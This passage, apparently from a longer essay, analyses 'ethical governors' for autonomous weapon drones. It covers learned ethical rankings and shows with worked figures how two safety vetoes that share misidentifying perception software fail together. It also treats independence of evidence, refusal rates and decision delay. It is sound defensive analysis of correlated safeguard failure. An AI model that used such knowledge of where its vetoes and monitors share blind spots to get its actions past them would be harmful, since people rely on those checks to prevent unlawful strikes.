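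Designers could also derive the ranking from expert judgments. *Practical Challenges* describes GenEth, software that learns how to compare two options from ethicists' verdicts on sample cases. For a care robot with eight ethical considerations, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, GenEth divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions and identified the better option in each. The robot can cite the relevant region to justify its choice. But the robot had only six actions to choose from, such as recharging itself or reminding a patient to take medicine. A governor for war would need far more sample cases, and the experts might never agree about the mortar crew.

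### Two vetoes with the same blind spot

The usual argument for combining designs is that one part will catch the other's mistakes. Suppose a drone has a rule checker and a simulator, and either can block a shot. Out of every 1,000 unlawful shots the controller proposes, each part alone would wrongly permit 50.

If the simulator and the rule checker each permit 5% of unlawful shots, and their mistakes are independent, both will permit the same unlawful shot 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

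Now suppose that 40 of each veto's 50 mistakes happen because the perception software has labelled a civilian as a fighter. Both vetoes receive the same label, so both permit the same 40 shots. Their other 10 mistakes are independent and almost never coincide. The drone therefore fires about 40 unlawful shots in 1,000, which is 16 times as many as if all the mistakes were independent. Adding the second veto has reduced the total only from 50 to 40.

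The figures are invented, but the shared part could well be large, since most collateral damage incidents in American experience result from misidentified targets. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a milder example based on a measured correlation. Two steps in a computer-security system each fail 5% of the time. If they served as backups for each other, both would fail about 1.67% of the time, 6.7 times the rate for independent failures. If safeguards always fail together, adding more of them doesn't help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that ten such safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, would still all fail 10% of the time.

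Building the two parts separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program and the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), classic studies of this kind showed that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, because they share a specification or because some inputs are hard. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that errors also coincide across machine learning models, particularly when the models share algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. Two target classifiers from rival companies could therefore both mistake the same hoe for a rifle.

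*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* suggests borrowing a practice from data centres, where engineers keep backup copies on separate racks and power supplies. A hybrid governor could likewise give its two parts different evidence. The rule checker might use the drone's camera, and the simulator might use radar tracks and a separately maintained map.

Independence can matter more than accuracy. A second veto that wrongly permits 20% of unlawful shots, but errs independently of the first, would reduce the share of unlawful shots the drone permits to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. The more accurate veto that shared the camera only reduced it to 4%.

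### Refusals and delay

A second veto also blocks more lawful shots. If each veto wrongly refuses 10% of them and the mistakes are independent, the drone refuses 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If errors in shared perception cause 8 of each veto's 10 percentage points, the drone refuses only about 12%. Shared errors make a hybrid more dangerous but less obstructive, so a commander who judges it by how rarely it interferes could prefer the more dangerous version.

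Combining methods also takes time. On a laptop, Kolker and colleagues' planner took 52 milliseconds with two moral theories and up to 77 with three. That is fast, but Hal's problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and Kolker and colleagues expect the computing time to grow exponentially on larger problems. Dennis and colleagues needed 21 to 25 seconds to prove each property of their aircraft's choices, but they did this before the mission, so it did not slow the aircraft down.

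Delay can also put a rule checker's verdict out of date. If a shot passes the rule check and the simulation then runs for two seconds, a bus travelling at 30 miles per hour moves 88 feet, and a soldier has time to raise his hands. The governor should therefore check the prohibitions again just before firing, even if it has already used them to narrow the options. Arkin's logic is simple enough that a second check would take almost no time, if the perception software can update the scene just as quickly.
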